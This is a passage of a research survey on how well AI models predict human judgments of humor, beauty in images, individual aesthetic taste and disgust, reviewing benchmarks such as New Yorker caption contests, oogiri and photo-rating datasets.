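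Theories of humor mostly concern what makes something a joke, and none of those described here predicts how much anyone will laugh. According to relief theory, laughter releases tension. According to superiority theory, we laugh at other people's failings, which raises the question of whether a cruel joke can be funny. Incongruity theory traces humor to things that don't fit together, and benign violation theory to things that break a norm but turn out to be harmless. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) turned theories like these into personas for a joke-writing model, such as a neurotic for relief and a cynic for superiority. In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls proposed that people get a joke in two stages. They first notice that the punchline doesn't fit the setup, then find a rule that makes it fit. In one cartoon, for example, a man in a suit tells a crowd of forest animals, "As a weasel,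 I need your vote." The reader wonders why a candidate would say this, then remembers that people call politicians weasels.

### The New Yorker caption contest

Every week the *New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. It typically receives about 6,000. Editors remove captions that are offensive, unfunny or contain personal information, and the public rates the rest online as unfunny (1 point), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released 284 million of these ratings, from 365 contests, in *Humor in AI*. The voting system shows more successful captions more often, so captions in the top 5 percent have about 820 ratings each and those in the bottom half about 85. The average rating is 1.21, and even the ten best captions of a week average 1.82.

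*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2023), by Jack Hessel and colleagues, had already used part of this collection to test whether models could match captions to cartoons, choose the funnier of two captions, and explain the joke. Later researchers kept the second test, in which one caption comes from the ten most popular and the other from around 1,000th place. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, working from a written description of the cartoon, picked the more popular caption 67 percent of the time. Paid online raters did so about 61 percent of the time, presumably because one person's taste poorly predicts what a crowd of *New Yorker* readers will like. When choosing between groups of ten captions, a former cartoon editor of the magazine was right 94 percent of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo at best 77.5 percent.

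In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on pairs to 84.7 percent. (They had reported 82.4 percent in a preprint nine months earlier.) They split the task into seeing what is in the cartoon, getting the joke, and knowing what this audience likes.

The model read descriptions of the cartoons, and 23.5 percent of the ones GPT-4o wrote contained mistakes. For example, GPT-4o described a snake swallowing a calf-like animal as a turtle with a snake-like tongue. The researchers pointed out the errors and had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions. With the corrected descriptions and five worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing captions rose from 70 to 73 percent.

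To help GPT-4o get the jokes, the researchers gave it each caption with an explanation written by o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Accuracy rose to 76 percent. Explanations that GPT-4o wrote for itself lowered it to 71 percent. A humor expert judged that over 85 percent of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke, so by this point failure to understand the captions was probably not the main obstacle.

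The third problem was the audience's taste. The researchers first told GPT-4o to imagine being various people. As a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up reading the magazine, it scored 76.5 percent, compared with 73.5 percent with no persona, but a difference of three points on 200 pairs could easily be chance. Telling it to be Bob Mankoff, the editor who created the contest, made no difference. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, did work. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests and tested it on 100 other contests. They also used a harder test, which compares captions ranked around 30th and 300th.

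| Who chose | Top ten against about 1,000th | About 30th against about 300th |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| o3, prompted | 67.0% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned and given explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

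The experts included well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, and Mankoff was the best of them. Unlike the model, they saw the cartoons themselves. They judged only 50, so their majority vote of 84 percent has a standard error of about five points, which is too large to show whether the model or the panel was better. They were also told to pick the funniest caption rather than guess what voters had picked, while the fine-tuned model had been trained on thousands of this audience's choices. The experts' tastes differed a good deal. Two experts chose the same caption in 77 percent of the easier pairs and 68 percent of the harder ones, and Zhou and colleagues report Fleiss' kappas of 0.36 and 0.23.

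### Explaining a joke and rating it

If o1-preview could explain most of the captions, models must have lacked something other than understanding. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, built HumorBench, a test of explanation alone. For each of about 300 captioned cartoons, they listed one to three facts that a correct explanation must mention. In one cartoon of two sharks, one has a swimmer standing on its back and asks for help with the groceries. A correct explanation must mention that the sharks regard the swimmer as groceries. The model being tested explains the joke in its own words, and GPT-4o checks whether the explanation includes each fact. GPT-4o agreed with human experts 92 percent of the time but was somewhat lenient, passing about 15 percent of the answers that the experts had failed.

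OpenAI's o3 mentioned 87.5 percent of the required facts in its explanations, but it picked the more popular of two captions only 67 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent on pairs and almost nothing on explanations, so the contrast is greater than the difference between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 80 percent on explanations and 58.4 percent on pairs.

Progress on the two tasks has also differed. Newer models explained jokes better than their older versions, and reasoning models generally did better than the ordinary models they were built from. This held even for models trained to reason only on mathematics, science and programming, so a model can get better at explaining jokes without any training on jokes. Models that scored higher on HumorBench also tended to score higher on tests of abstract reasoning and graduate-level science. On the caption pairs, though,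 o3 did no better in 2025 than GPT-4 Turbo had in 2024.

Understanding still helps with rating, since adding explanations raised the fine-tuned model's score from 79.4 to 84.7 percent. Even the best models miss some jokes. On the 100 facts that models most often left out, o3 scored about 60 percent. In one of these cartoons, a distressed elf at a laptop describes a message from Santa as going far beyond jolly. No model pointed out that Santa was making an inappropriate advance to an employee.

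### Party games and short jokes

Results on other kinds of humor are mostly weaker. In the party game *Cards Against Humanity*, players complete a sentence with the funniest of several cards, many of them crude. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) took 4,947 rounds from an online version in which one player chose among ten cards, and gave the same choices to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

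The models picked the player's card 13 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Ignoring the sentence and picking whichever card had won most often in other rounds did better, at 19.1 percent. A conventional machine learning model trained on 84,110 other rounds reached 19.8 percent.

Any two of the language models agreed in 21 to 45 percent of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the players. Fettach and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are converging on a sense of humor that people don't share. Some of the agreement may instead come from the models' preferences for certain topics and positions in the list. Four of the five models chose cards about bodies and bodily fluids 31 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for players, and all five were less likely than players to choose cards about politics or identity. Some also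 favored particular positions, such as third or last. A simple formula that used only each card's topics and position predicted up to 36 percent of a model's choices.

Each round records only one player's choice, so we can't tell from the data how often two people would have picked the same card. (Collections such as Jester, in which many people rate the same jokes, are better for that.) A low score for the models may therefore be partly due to disagreement among players. Assuming ratings follow a bell curve, even a perfect model of the average player would pick a given player's card only about 21 percent of the time if two players' ratings correlate at 0.1, and about 27 percent if they correlate at 0.2. The trained model's 19.8 percent is what we would expect if players agree very little, but it could also mean that the model was poor.

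Disagreement between people is a weaker excuse for poor predictions in oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a prompt. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, took 200 prompts from two oogiri websites. For each prompt, they chose the answers with the most votes, an average number of votes and the fewest votes. They added a serious answer, three jokes written by models, and an answer that had won the most votes for an unrelated prompt. Four Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for overall funniness and five other qualities, and so did GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

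The models put the three human answers in the right order 50.9 to 54.1 percent of the time. Sakabe and colleagues don't state the chance level, which is 50 percent if they counted pairs of answers and 17 percent if they counted complete orderings of all three. They almost certainly counted pairs, because the models barely distinguished the three groups. GPT-4.1, for example, gave them average scores of 2.64, 2.60 and 2.46. If they did count pairs, the models did little better than guessing. Human raters gave the same groups average scores of 2.56, 1.91 and 1.23. Judging from those averages and the spread around them, four strangers' combined ratings would put about 80 percent of pairs in the same order as the websites' voters did, so the models failed to learn a fairly clear consensus.

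Gemini greatly overrated answers borrowed from other prompts. People gave these answers an average of 0.68 for funniness, since they made no sense with the new prompt, but Gemini gave them 3.29, almost as much as the 3.36 it gave the most popular human answers. People's funniness ratings correlated most strongly with empathy, meaning how easily they could relate to the answer, while the models' correlated most strongly with novelty, and an answer to a different prompt is novel. Sakabe and colleagues use Suls's two stages to explain why the models' own jokes fell short: the models could produce an incongruity but not a resolution that people could relate to. The same explanation fits the models' ratings. These errors are much larger than Grace's comparison with faces would suggest, although nobody had trained these models on oogiri votes.

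One recent result looks much better. In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir tested OpenAI's models in March 2026 on 80 two-sentence texts. ChatGPT wrote some of the second sentences as ordinary, unfunny remarks, and a joke-writing program called Witscript wrote the rest. Seven professional joke writers rated each text from 0 to 3 for how funny typical American adults would find it. The seven agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40. Toplyn and Amir therefore kept the three raters who had spread their ratings most evenly over the scale, whose alpha was 0.68, and used their median rating as the standard. With no training on the task, GPT-5.1 had a weighted kappa of 0.74 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with this standard. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large misses more than small ones. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model, had a kappa of only 0.29.

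However, a model could get scores like GPT-5.1's without distinguishing funnier jokes from less funny ones. The three experts rated about 25 percent of the texts 0, 20 percent 1, 20 percent 2 and 35 percent 3. With those proportions, a rater who gave a 0 to every text the experts rated 0, and a 2 to everything else, would have a weighted kappa of about 0.75 and a Spearman correlation of about 0.78. GPT-5.1 may well do more than this, but the overall scores don't distinguish predicting funniness from recognizing a joke. A fairer test would leave out the texts that aren't jokes.

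### Models as judges of jokes

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers use models as judges. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine models write jokes on the same prompts, and had Llama 3.3 70B (also one of the nine writers) and Qwen 2.5 72B decide which joke in each pair was funnier. They ranked the writers separately by each judge's decisions. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.889, which means the judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of writers the same way. *HumorGen* reports similar values for the same judges and 15 writers, 0.87 on one set of prompts and 0.83 on another.

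All the raters behind those figures are models. In the *Cards Against Humanity* study, models agreed with each other far more than with the players, which is a good reason not to treat agreement among models as a substitute for asking people. Ajayi and Mitra also found that no model was a reliable judge of humor by default. Some gave nearly every joke the same score, and some favored jokes by models from their own family. They reduced these problems by having the judge identify how each joke worked before choosing.

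*HumorRank* also includes a study with human raters. On difficult pairs, in which both jokes were funny, agreement between people and models tracked agreement between people. This is encouraging, but when people agree only a little with each other, a model can match that level of agreement without predicting anyone's choices very well. For *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra had people judge 60 pairs of jokes without knowing which models had written them. Human judgments are particularly important for *HumorGen* because Llama also selected the jokes used to train Ajayi and Mitra's own joke writer. A high rank from Llama could partly reflect that the writer was trained to match Llama's preferences. Qwen's similar ranking makes this less likely, but Qwen could share some of those preferences.

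### Why caption ranking went better

Training on the audience's own votes explains much of the difference. Without it, models ranked captions with 52 to 71 percent accuracy, which is modest for captions so far apart in popularity. The language models in the card game, oogiri and *JEST* studies had no such training. Zhou and colleagues gained about 13 points by training on only 5,580 pairs, but almost nothing by describing the audience in words.

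Yet the conventional model trained on 84,110 rounds of the card game did barely better than the rule of picking popular cards. One likely reason is that it had to predict a single player's choice, for which the best possible accuracy is much lower than for the average of dozens or hundreds of votes.

Accuracy also depends on how far apart the captions are in funniness. If funniness follows a bell-shaped distribution among the 6,000 captions in a contest, a model whose scores correlate with the average votes at 0.5 would get about 81 percent of the easier pairs right and 64 percent of the harder ones. Zhou and colleagues' best model scored 84.7 and 63.0 percent, so a single correlation of around 0.5 roughly accounts for both results. With random pairs from the same contest, a model with that correlation would get 67 percent right. The 84.7 percent therefore depends heavily on which captions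 the researchers chose to compare. Small differences in funniness don't explain the failure on oogiri, though, because the answers there ranged from most to least popular and people could tell them apart.

Culture may explain some of that failure, if the models had seen less Japanese comedy than American. But the studies also differ in format. The oogiri models scored one answer at a time, which makes it easy to give everything a generous 3, while the caption models chose between two. No study here gave the same models the same task in two cultures, so it is unclear how much of the difference is cultural. Models also did poorly at *Cards Against Humanity*, even though its players are mostly Western, as are four of the five companies behind the models. Audiences can also differ within one culture. The paid raters who scored 61 percent on *New Yorker* captions may have had a different sense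 of humor from the magazine's readers.

A correlation of about 0.5 is well below the ceiling set by the reliability of the votes. Even if two voters' ratings correlated at only 0.05, the average of 85 votes would have a reliability of 0.82, and a perfect model would correlate with it at 0.90. The ceiling is higher still for the top captions, which have nearly ten times as many votes. The fine-tuned model had learned a good deal about what these voters like, but, like the experts, it left most of the variation in their average response unexplained.

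This is so far only weak evidence against the view that people's responses can be learned from enough ratings, because Zhou and colleagues used a tiny fraction of the 284 million votes and GPT-4o is now an old model. The newest models in any of these studies date from early 2026. Newer ones will probably explain jokes better, but results on caption pairs stayed flat from GPT-4 Turbo to o3, which suggests that general ability won't be enough without training on what a particular audience finds funny. A better test would be to train a current model on most of the votes and see whether its predictions correlate with the remaining votes at close to 0.9.

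## Predicting what people find beautiful

Models are much better at predicting the average response to pictures than to jokes. Most research on predicting beauty uses photographs and paintings, which leaves out music, poetry and much else that people call beautiful.

### How a predictor works

An aesthetic predictor usually has two parts. The first is a vision network that somebody has already trained for another job, such as naming the objects in photographs or matching images with captions. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The second part is a regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

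predicted score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ... + wₙfₙ

Researchers choose the weights that bring the predictions closest to the average ratings of the training pictures, then test those weights on other pictures. If there are more features than rated pictures, some set of weights will fit the training ratings perfectly and still predict the ratings of other pictures badly. A common remedy is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

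This simple method works well. In *From Concepts to Judgments*, Liu and Wagemans (2026) took 1,024 features per picture from a version of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. On PARA, a collection of 31,220 photographs, the predictions of a linear regression on those features had a correlation of 0.872 with the average ratings. The best model they compared it with, Charm (2025), reached 0.905.

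Earlier researchers measured hand-picked properties such as color and edges. Collections like AVA (2012), which has about 250,000 scored photographs, later made it practical to train neural networks directly on the ratings. The table gives the best Spearman correlations that Liu and Wagemans report on four newer collections. They mainly compared models of similar size, so larger models may do better.

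| Collection | Contents | Best correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | 31,220 photographs, about 25 ratings each | 0.905 | Charm |
| LAPIS | 11,723 artworks, about 24 ratings each | 0.817 | Liu and Wagemans |
| AADB | 10,000 photographs | 0.754 | Charm |
| BAID | 60,337 artworks, scored by contest votes | 0.502 | Liu and Wagemans |

BAID's scores are unusual because they come from votes in monthly online contests, which usually have a theme. The scores therefore partly reflect how well a picture suited the theme and how popular it was.

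Liu and Wagemans also tested a predictor that used only qualities people have names for. To find the "rule of thirds" among CLIP's features, for example, they took the 100 photographs that scored highest on that quality and the 100 that scored lowest, and found the direction that best separated the two groups. Eleven such qualities predicted the AADB ratings with a correlation of 0.697, compared with 0.740 for all 1,024 features. Interesting content had the largest weight, and repetition had almost none. For the artworks in LAPIS, 26 styles and seven genres were enough for a correlation of 0.805, so much of the average response to these artworks can be predicted from what kind of picture each one is. Flower paintings had the largest positive weight and minimalism the lowest.

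### Features learned for other purposes

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested how well features from 180 networks, none trained on beauty or emotion, could predict beauty ratings. They used OASIS, a set of 900 photographs chosen to span a wide range of pleasantness and emotional intensity. For each layer of each network, they fitted a regression from the layer's features to the average ratings of 899 photographs, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every photograph.

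Predictions from the 72 networks that had learned to name objects had an average correlation of 0.75 with the mean beauty ratings. The typical network's predictions were closer to the group's average than 74 percent of individual raters. As with some of the color words, the networks had an advantage because their predictions stayed near the middle of human responses.

Training improved the predictions a great deal, and no network with random weights did better than its trained counterpart. The best features came from the last layers, which respond more to whole objects and scenes than to edges. Using labels in training made much less difference. Across beauty, pleasantness and emotional intensity, predictions from 22 networks trained on images without labels had an average correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, the same as for networks trained to name what was in the image.

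A companion paper by Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, compares networks trained on images, text, or both. The text-only models used captions that another model wrote for the OASIS photographs. Explainable variance is the squared correlation divided by the highest squared correlation possible given the noise in the ratings.

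| Source of the features | Explainable variance | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Images only, average of 18 networks | 61% | 0.77 |
| Images only, best network | 75% | 0.85 |
| Images matched with captions (CLIP) | 81–87% | 0.89–0.92 |
| Captions only, GPT-2 | 39% | 0.61 |
| Captions only, best combination | 60% | 0.76 |

The best CLIP model comes fairly close to the reliability ceiling of about 0.99. Its advantage over image-only networks may be due to the size of its training set (400 million captioned images) as well as to language. A more controlled comparison used networks of the same design, all trained on the same 15 million images. Adding captions to image-only training let the networks explain about seven percentage points more of the explainable variance, but replacing image-only training with caption training made no clear difference.

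The result for captions is surprising because a one-line description leaves out most of what one would expect to make a photograph beautiful. It suggests that many of the differences in ratings in this set depend on subject matter, so that a sunset rates above a pile of rubbish however well the rubbish is photographed. The captions came from fairly weak models that made obvious mistakes, so better captions would probably predict the ratings more accurately. But passing CLIP's image features through GPT-2 added almost nothing to what those features already predicted.

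These results fit Grace's expectation that a model can learn values much as it learns faces. Networks that had learned only what the world looks like contained most of the information needed to predict average beauty ratings, and 900 rated photographs were enough to extract it. Humor has so far been harder to predict, and thousands of pairs of captions left most of the variation in *New Yorker* votes unexplained.

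However, the regressions did not transfer well to other sets of pictures. When Conwell and colleagues fitted weights to landscapes in one collection and tested them on landscapes in another, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.45 in one direction and 0.47 in the other. Weights fitted to the beauty of faces gave predictions that correlated with ratings of the OASIS photographs at only 0.06. A predictor can be accurate on pictures like those it was trained on and nearly useless on others, which is a reason for caution when developers train image generators on aesthetic scores.

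Beauty ratings were also harder to predict for art than for other subjects. In a second collection of 562 images, predictions from the object-recognition networks correlated with average beauty ratings at 0.88 for faces but only 0.45 for artworks. Much of this gap probably reflects greater disagreement between people about art. One person's ratings correlated with everyone else's average at 0.58 for landscapes and 0.28 for art.

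Conwell and colleagues report that CLIP explained 92 percent of the explainable variance for art, but the confidence interval runs from 64 to 120 percent. They also divided the explained variance by the square of the reliability, although the most a model can explain is the reliability itself, which makes their percentages too high. Dividing by the reliability instead hardly changes the results for OASIS, where the reliability is 0.99. For the whole second collection, where it is 0.86, the correction lowers the object-recognition networks' average from 61 percent to about 52.

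### How much taste people share

A model can predict people's average beauty ratings almost perfectly and still predict one person's ratings poorly. How well it predicts an individual's ratings depends on how much people's tastes agree.

*A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes the usual way to measure how much of people's taste is shared. Researchers divide the variance in ratings into parts due to the item, the rater, and the combination of the two. The item's part is shared taste, such as everyone finding smiling faces more attractive. The rater's part reflects how generously each person rates overall. The combination's part reflects individual preferences, such as one person liking a particular face more than other people do. It also contains noise, so researchers ask people to rate the same items twice to see which preferences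 last.

Two correlations give a quick estimate of how much of people's lasting taste is shared. Let S be the fraction of the variance in ratings that comes from shared taste, and P the fraction that comes from lasting personal taste. Two people's ratings correlate at S, as in the derivation of the reliability ceiling. One person's first and second ratings correlate at S + P, because they also reflect the same personal taste. Dividing the first correlation by the second gives S/(S + P), the shared fraction of lasting taste.

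*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this comparison for judgments of unfamiliar faces. When people rated the faces on gender, they agreed with each other almost as well as they agreed with their own repeated ratings, while ratings of dominance were much more personal. The next table compares those results with beauty ratings from XPASS-Vis, a collection described below, and for the abstract artworks in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. The last column is the ratio of the other two.

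| What people rated | Two people | Same person twice | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of faces | 0.79 | 0.87 | 91% |
| Dominance of faces | 0.37 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Artworks in many styles | 0.24 | 0.57 | 42% |
| Landscapes | 0.23 | 0.59 | 39% |
| Fashion | 0.19 | 0.58 | 33% |
| Abstract artworks | 0.2 | 0.71 | 28% |

People agree moderately about which faces are attractive. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* cites an analysis by Hönekopp, who found that shared taste accounts for only about half of the lasting variation in ratings of facial attractiveness. Earlier researchers had concluded from average ratings that people largely agree about attractive faces. The paper itself found that taste in voices is also highly personal.

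The rows for art, landscapes and fashion come from *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026), in which 129 people, mostly from Japan and China, rated how aesthetic they found more than 200 items of each kind. They rated a dozen of each kind twice. The study's measure of agreement between people treats a difference in how generous they are overall as disagreement, so the shared parts in those three rows are probably somewhat too low.

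Landscapes did no better than art in XPASS-Vis, although people agreed much more about landscapes than about art in Conwell and colleagues' second collection. The choice of pictures may explain the difference, since the XPASS-Vis landscapes were clips from videos of people walking through places in 101 countries and may include few scenes that almost everyone finds ugly or spectacular. Hönekopp's results for faces also depended considerably on how varied the faces were. The percentage of taste that people share is therefore not fixed, though Higashi has compared how people differ across ten datasets.

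XPASS-Vis takes its artworks from LAPIS, so it also gives a rough ceiling for scores on the LAPIS benchmark. If two raters correlate at 0.24, the average of 24 raters has a reliability of 0.88, and a perfect model would correlate with that average at 0.94. The best score is 0.82, well below the ceiling, so models have only partly learned even the average response to art.

### Predicting one person's ratings

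Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, measured how much less accurately a model predicts individual ratings than average ones. The predictions of NIMA, a standard model from 2018, had a correlation of 0.875 with average ratings for the photographs in PARA and 0.806 for the artworks in LAPIS. With individual ratings, the correlations fell to 0.570 and 0.384.

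They also proved that if a model ignores who is rating, its error in predicting the average rating can never be larger than its average error in predicting individual ratings. For example, if two people rate a painting 2 and 4, a prediction of 3 matches the average exactly but is off by 1 for each person.

Chen and colleagues then trained models on individual ratings, along with information about each rater, such as age, education and experience with art. One model's predictions correlated with individual ratings of new pictures at 0.741 for photographs and 0.711 for art. Its correlations with the average ratings were 0.860 and 0.783, only slightly lower than NIMA's. Perspectivist modeling therefore predicted individual ratings much more accurately than training on averages did, and predicted the averages almost as well.

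Some of the gain for individuals may have little to do with taste. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, point out that a model can raise a correlation computed over everyone's ratings together just by learning who gives high scores. They instead computed a separate correlation for each person, so a person's tendency to score high or low did not affect the result.

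Researchers used open models from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, which take both images and text. They studied one collection of art and one of photographs, with 200 people for each. For each person, they fitted a regression from features inside the model to that person's ratings of 100 pictures, then tested it on 50 other pictures. They compared this with a regression fitted to average ratings of the same pictures. On art, the personal regressions scored about 0.57 and the average ones about 0.42. On photographs, both scored about 0.6, so training on a person's own ratings barely helped.

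The people who rated the photographs agreed more with the average, which left less personal taste to learn. When Ryu and Yanaka repeated the test on the 50 people who agreed least with the average, personal training did help slightly, raising the correlation from 0.42 to 0.46 with one Gemma model.

They also looked for what the personal regressions were using. Eleven qualities they named, such as lighting and color harmony, worked almost as well as the model's full features for photographs, but not for art. With one Qwen model, using only those qualities lowered the correlation for art from 0.57 to 0.47, so the model's features contained information about art that the eleven qualities missed.

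The models made poor use of this information in their answers. When they were asked to rate the pictures in words, their ratings correlated with individuals' ratings at 0.46 to 0.57 for photographs and only 0.10 to 0.23 for art. Somebody who tested only those answers would have concluded that the models had learned very little about taste in art. But Ryu and Yanaka caution that information a regression can extract may play no part in how a model produces its answers.

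The XPASS-Vis results allow models to be compared with their ceilings. Hayashi and colleagues trained a model on average ratings, then adapted it to each person using 100 of that person's ratings and a profile. The ceilings in the table are the square roots of the agreement between people and of the agreement between a person's two ratings.

| | Average model | Rough ceiling | Personal model | Rough ceiling |
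|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Landscapes | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Fashion | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

The first pair of ceilings is probably too low, for the reason given above. Even so, the average models for art and landscapes had learned much of what average ratings can predict about one person's ratings. The personal models were only slightly better, although accounting for personal taste could have improved predictions far more. A hundred ratings may be too few to learn someone's taste in clothes.

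Hayashi and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn someone's taste from one kind of picture and apply it to another. Without any adjustment, the average correlation was 0.15. They then tried several ways of adapting the model without using ratings of the new kind of picture. The best raised the correlation to 0.28, about 60 percent of what personal models achieved with such ratings. They take this as encouraging evidence that personal taste carries over, though some of the 0.28 could instead come from preferences that nearly everyone has, such as a liking for certain colors.

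Some people are much harder to predict than others. When Conwell and colleagues fitted regressions to individual OASIS raters, the average correlation between predicted and actual beauty ratings was 0.43, but it ranged from −0.08 to 0.67 across raters. The models did best on people whose ratings resembled everyone else's. Each person had rated about the same number of photographs, so a lack of data does not explain the difference. The people who were hardest to predict could have had unusual taste or clicked carelessly, and only repeated ratings could distinguish the two.

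### Predicting taste from age, gender and education

A short description of a user is easier to collect than 100 ratings, but the evidence suggests that it predicts their ratings poorly. Hayashi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash each picture along with the rater's age, gender, nationality, education, interests and answers to a personality test. The models' predictions correlated with that person's ratings at 0.24 to 0.28 on average. The model trained on average ratings, which used no information about the person, reached 0.42. However, the three chat models had no example ratings, and Hayashi and colleagues did not try to improve the prompt.

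In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) tested 19 older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without a rater's age, gender or education in the prompt. Without these details, 17 models' judgments of how appealing photographs were came closer to women's than to men's. Seventeen models were closest to people aged 22 to 25, and 17 were closest to people with a university education. These counts show only which group was closest, and a small difference can decide that.

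Describing the viewer in the prompt could make a model's predictions less accurate. When the models had to name the emotion that a photograph evoked, 17 were closer to women's answers by default, but 17 were closer to men's when the prompt included gender. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash the viewer's gender made its answers slightly closer to men's and much further from women's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted fear more often for women, younger people and people with less education. Smaller models' answers generally varied more between groups than larger models' did.

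Gender may be a particularly poor predictor of taste in pictures. Of the characteristics Chen and colleagues examined, people's ratings differed least by gender and most by education. The only demographic difference that *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports in the OASIS ratings is that women gave higher beauty ratings than men to 12 of 14 pictures of nude couples.

Even average ratings depend on who gives them. Chen and colleagues trained models on ratings that excluded one demographic group, then tested them on that group's average ratings. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for photographs and from 0.29 to 0.75 for art, depending on the group. Differences in taste explain only part of this variation. People with only a primary education supplied 0.9 percent of the art ratings, and an average of so few ratings is noisy, which lowers the score any model could reach.

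### Interviewing people about their taste

Another approach is to ask people what they like. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, recruited 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men. Each rated 300 photographs from PARA from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, then answered 35 questions in a text chat with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions covered the subjects they liked, how pictures affected them, and their tastes outside photography. One copy of Claude asked the questions while another analyzed the answers and suggested what to ask about next.

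The system first trained an ordinary vision network on average ratings and adapted it to each person. Claude then looked at photographs whose ratings a simple model had predicted badly, read the interview notes, and proposed properties that might explain the errors. A Gemini model scored every photograph on each property, and a final model combined these scores with the vision network's prediction. Abe and colleagues set aside 45 of each person's photographs for testing.

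The system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the vision network alone, an improvement of 2.3 percent. On the 59 photographs people liked most, those that received a 5, the system's error was 21 percent smaller than the network's.

Removing the interview raised the system's error by only 0.003, to 0.552. Abe and colleagues call the interview crucial because only the version that included it beat the vision network by a statistically significant margin, but a proper test would compare the two versions of the system with each other. The participants, however, strongly agreed that the experiment had helped them understand their own taste, and gave an average of 5.5 out of 7 to the statement that the AI understood their preferences well.

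Five participants studied each person's 255 other ratings and a summary of the interview, then predicted the 45 test ratings. For 22 of the 30 people, the system had a smaller error than the best of the five participants. The vision network also beat the best participant for 22 people, so outperforming people did not require an interview.

Abe and colleagues suggest that human predictors did badly because their own taste biased their predictions. They found that when a predictor liked a photograph more than the target person did, the prediction was usually too high. But they subtracted the target person's rating from the prediction to get the error, and from the predictor's own rating to get the difference in taste. These two differences tend to rise and fall together even if the predictor's own taste has no influence on the prediction, so the finding is weak evidence of bias.

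The participants also rated the 45 test photographs again after more than two weeks. The system predicted their original ratings better than these new ratings did. Noise in the ratings could produce this result even if the system didn't know people's taste better than they did. Suppose each rating is a stable value plus a random error with standard deviation s. A perfect model of the stable value will typically miss a rating by s. A second rating has its own random error, so it will typically miss the first by √2 × s, about 41 percent more. Even an imperfect model can therefore beat the second rating if its error in estimating the stable value is smaller than s. People's taste may also change between the two ratings. A harder test would compare the system with the average of several later ratings by the same person, because averaging would cancel out much of the noise.

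## Predicting what people find disgusting

Disgust is a useful test case because some kinds of disgust are easy to learn and others are hard. Nearly everyone finds feces and rotting meat disgusting, but people disagree about eating crickets, about sex, and about whether fraud is disgusting or merely wrong. A model that had learned only the easy cases could still score well on most existing tests.

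### What a disgust label records

A disgust label can record whether a text expresses disgust, whether something disgusts the person who encounters it, or whether someone judges an act morally disgusting. These often differ. For example, a surgeon's calm description of an infected wound disgusts readers without expressing any disgust, while a complaint about a disgusting refund policy doesn't make readers feel physically disgusted.

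Text datasets mostly record the emotions a text expresses. In *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), an emotion-detection competition, raters selected every emotion they perceived in a text. *PromotionGo at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), which describes one of the entries, interprets the labels as what the speaker most likely felt, not what the reader felt.

Other studies don't separate disgust from moral judgment. On the original Disgust Scale, a questionnaire from 1994, agreeing that sex with animals is immoral counted as a sign of disgust. Conversely, a survey used in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, but respondents rate only how serious the moral violation is. Researchers can easily ask about both. In *Female Affective Perception of Mainstream and Paraphilic Pornography*, participants rated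 each image once for disgust and once for moral acceptability.

### Pathogen, sexual and moral disgust

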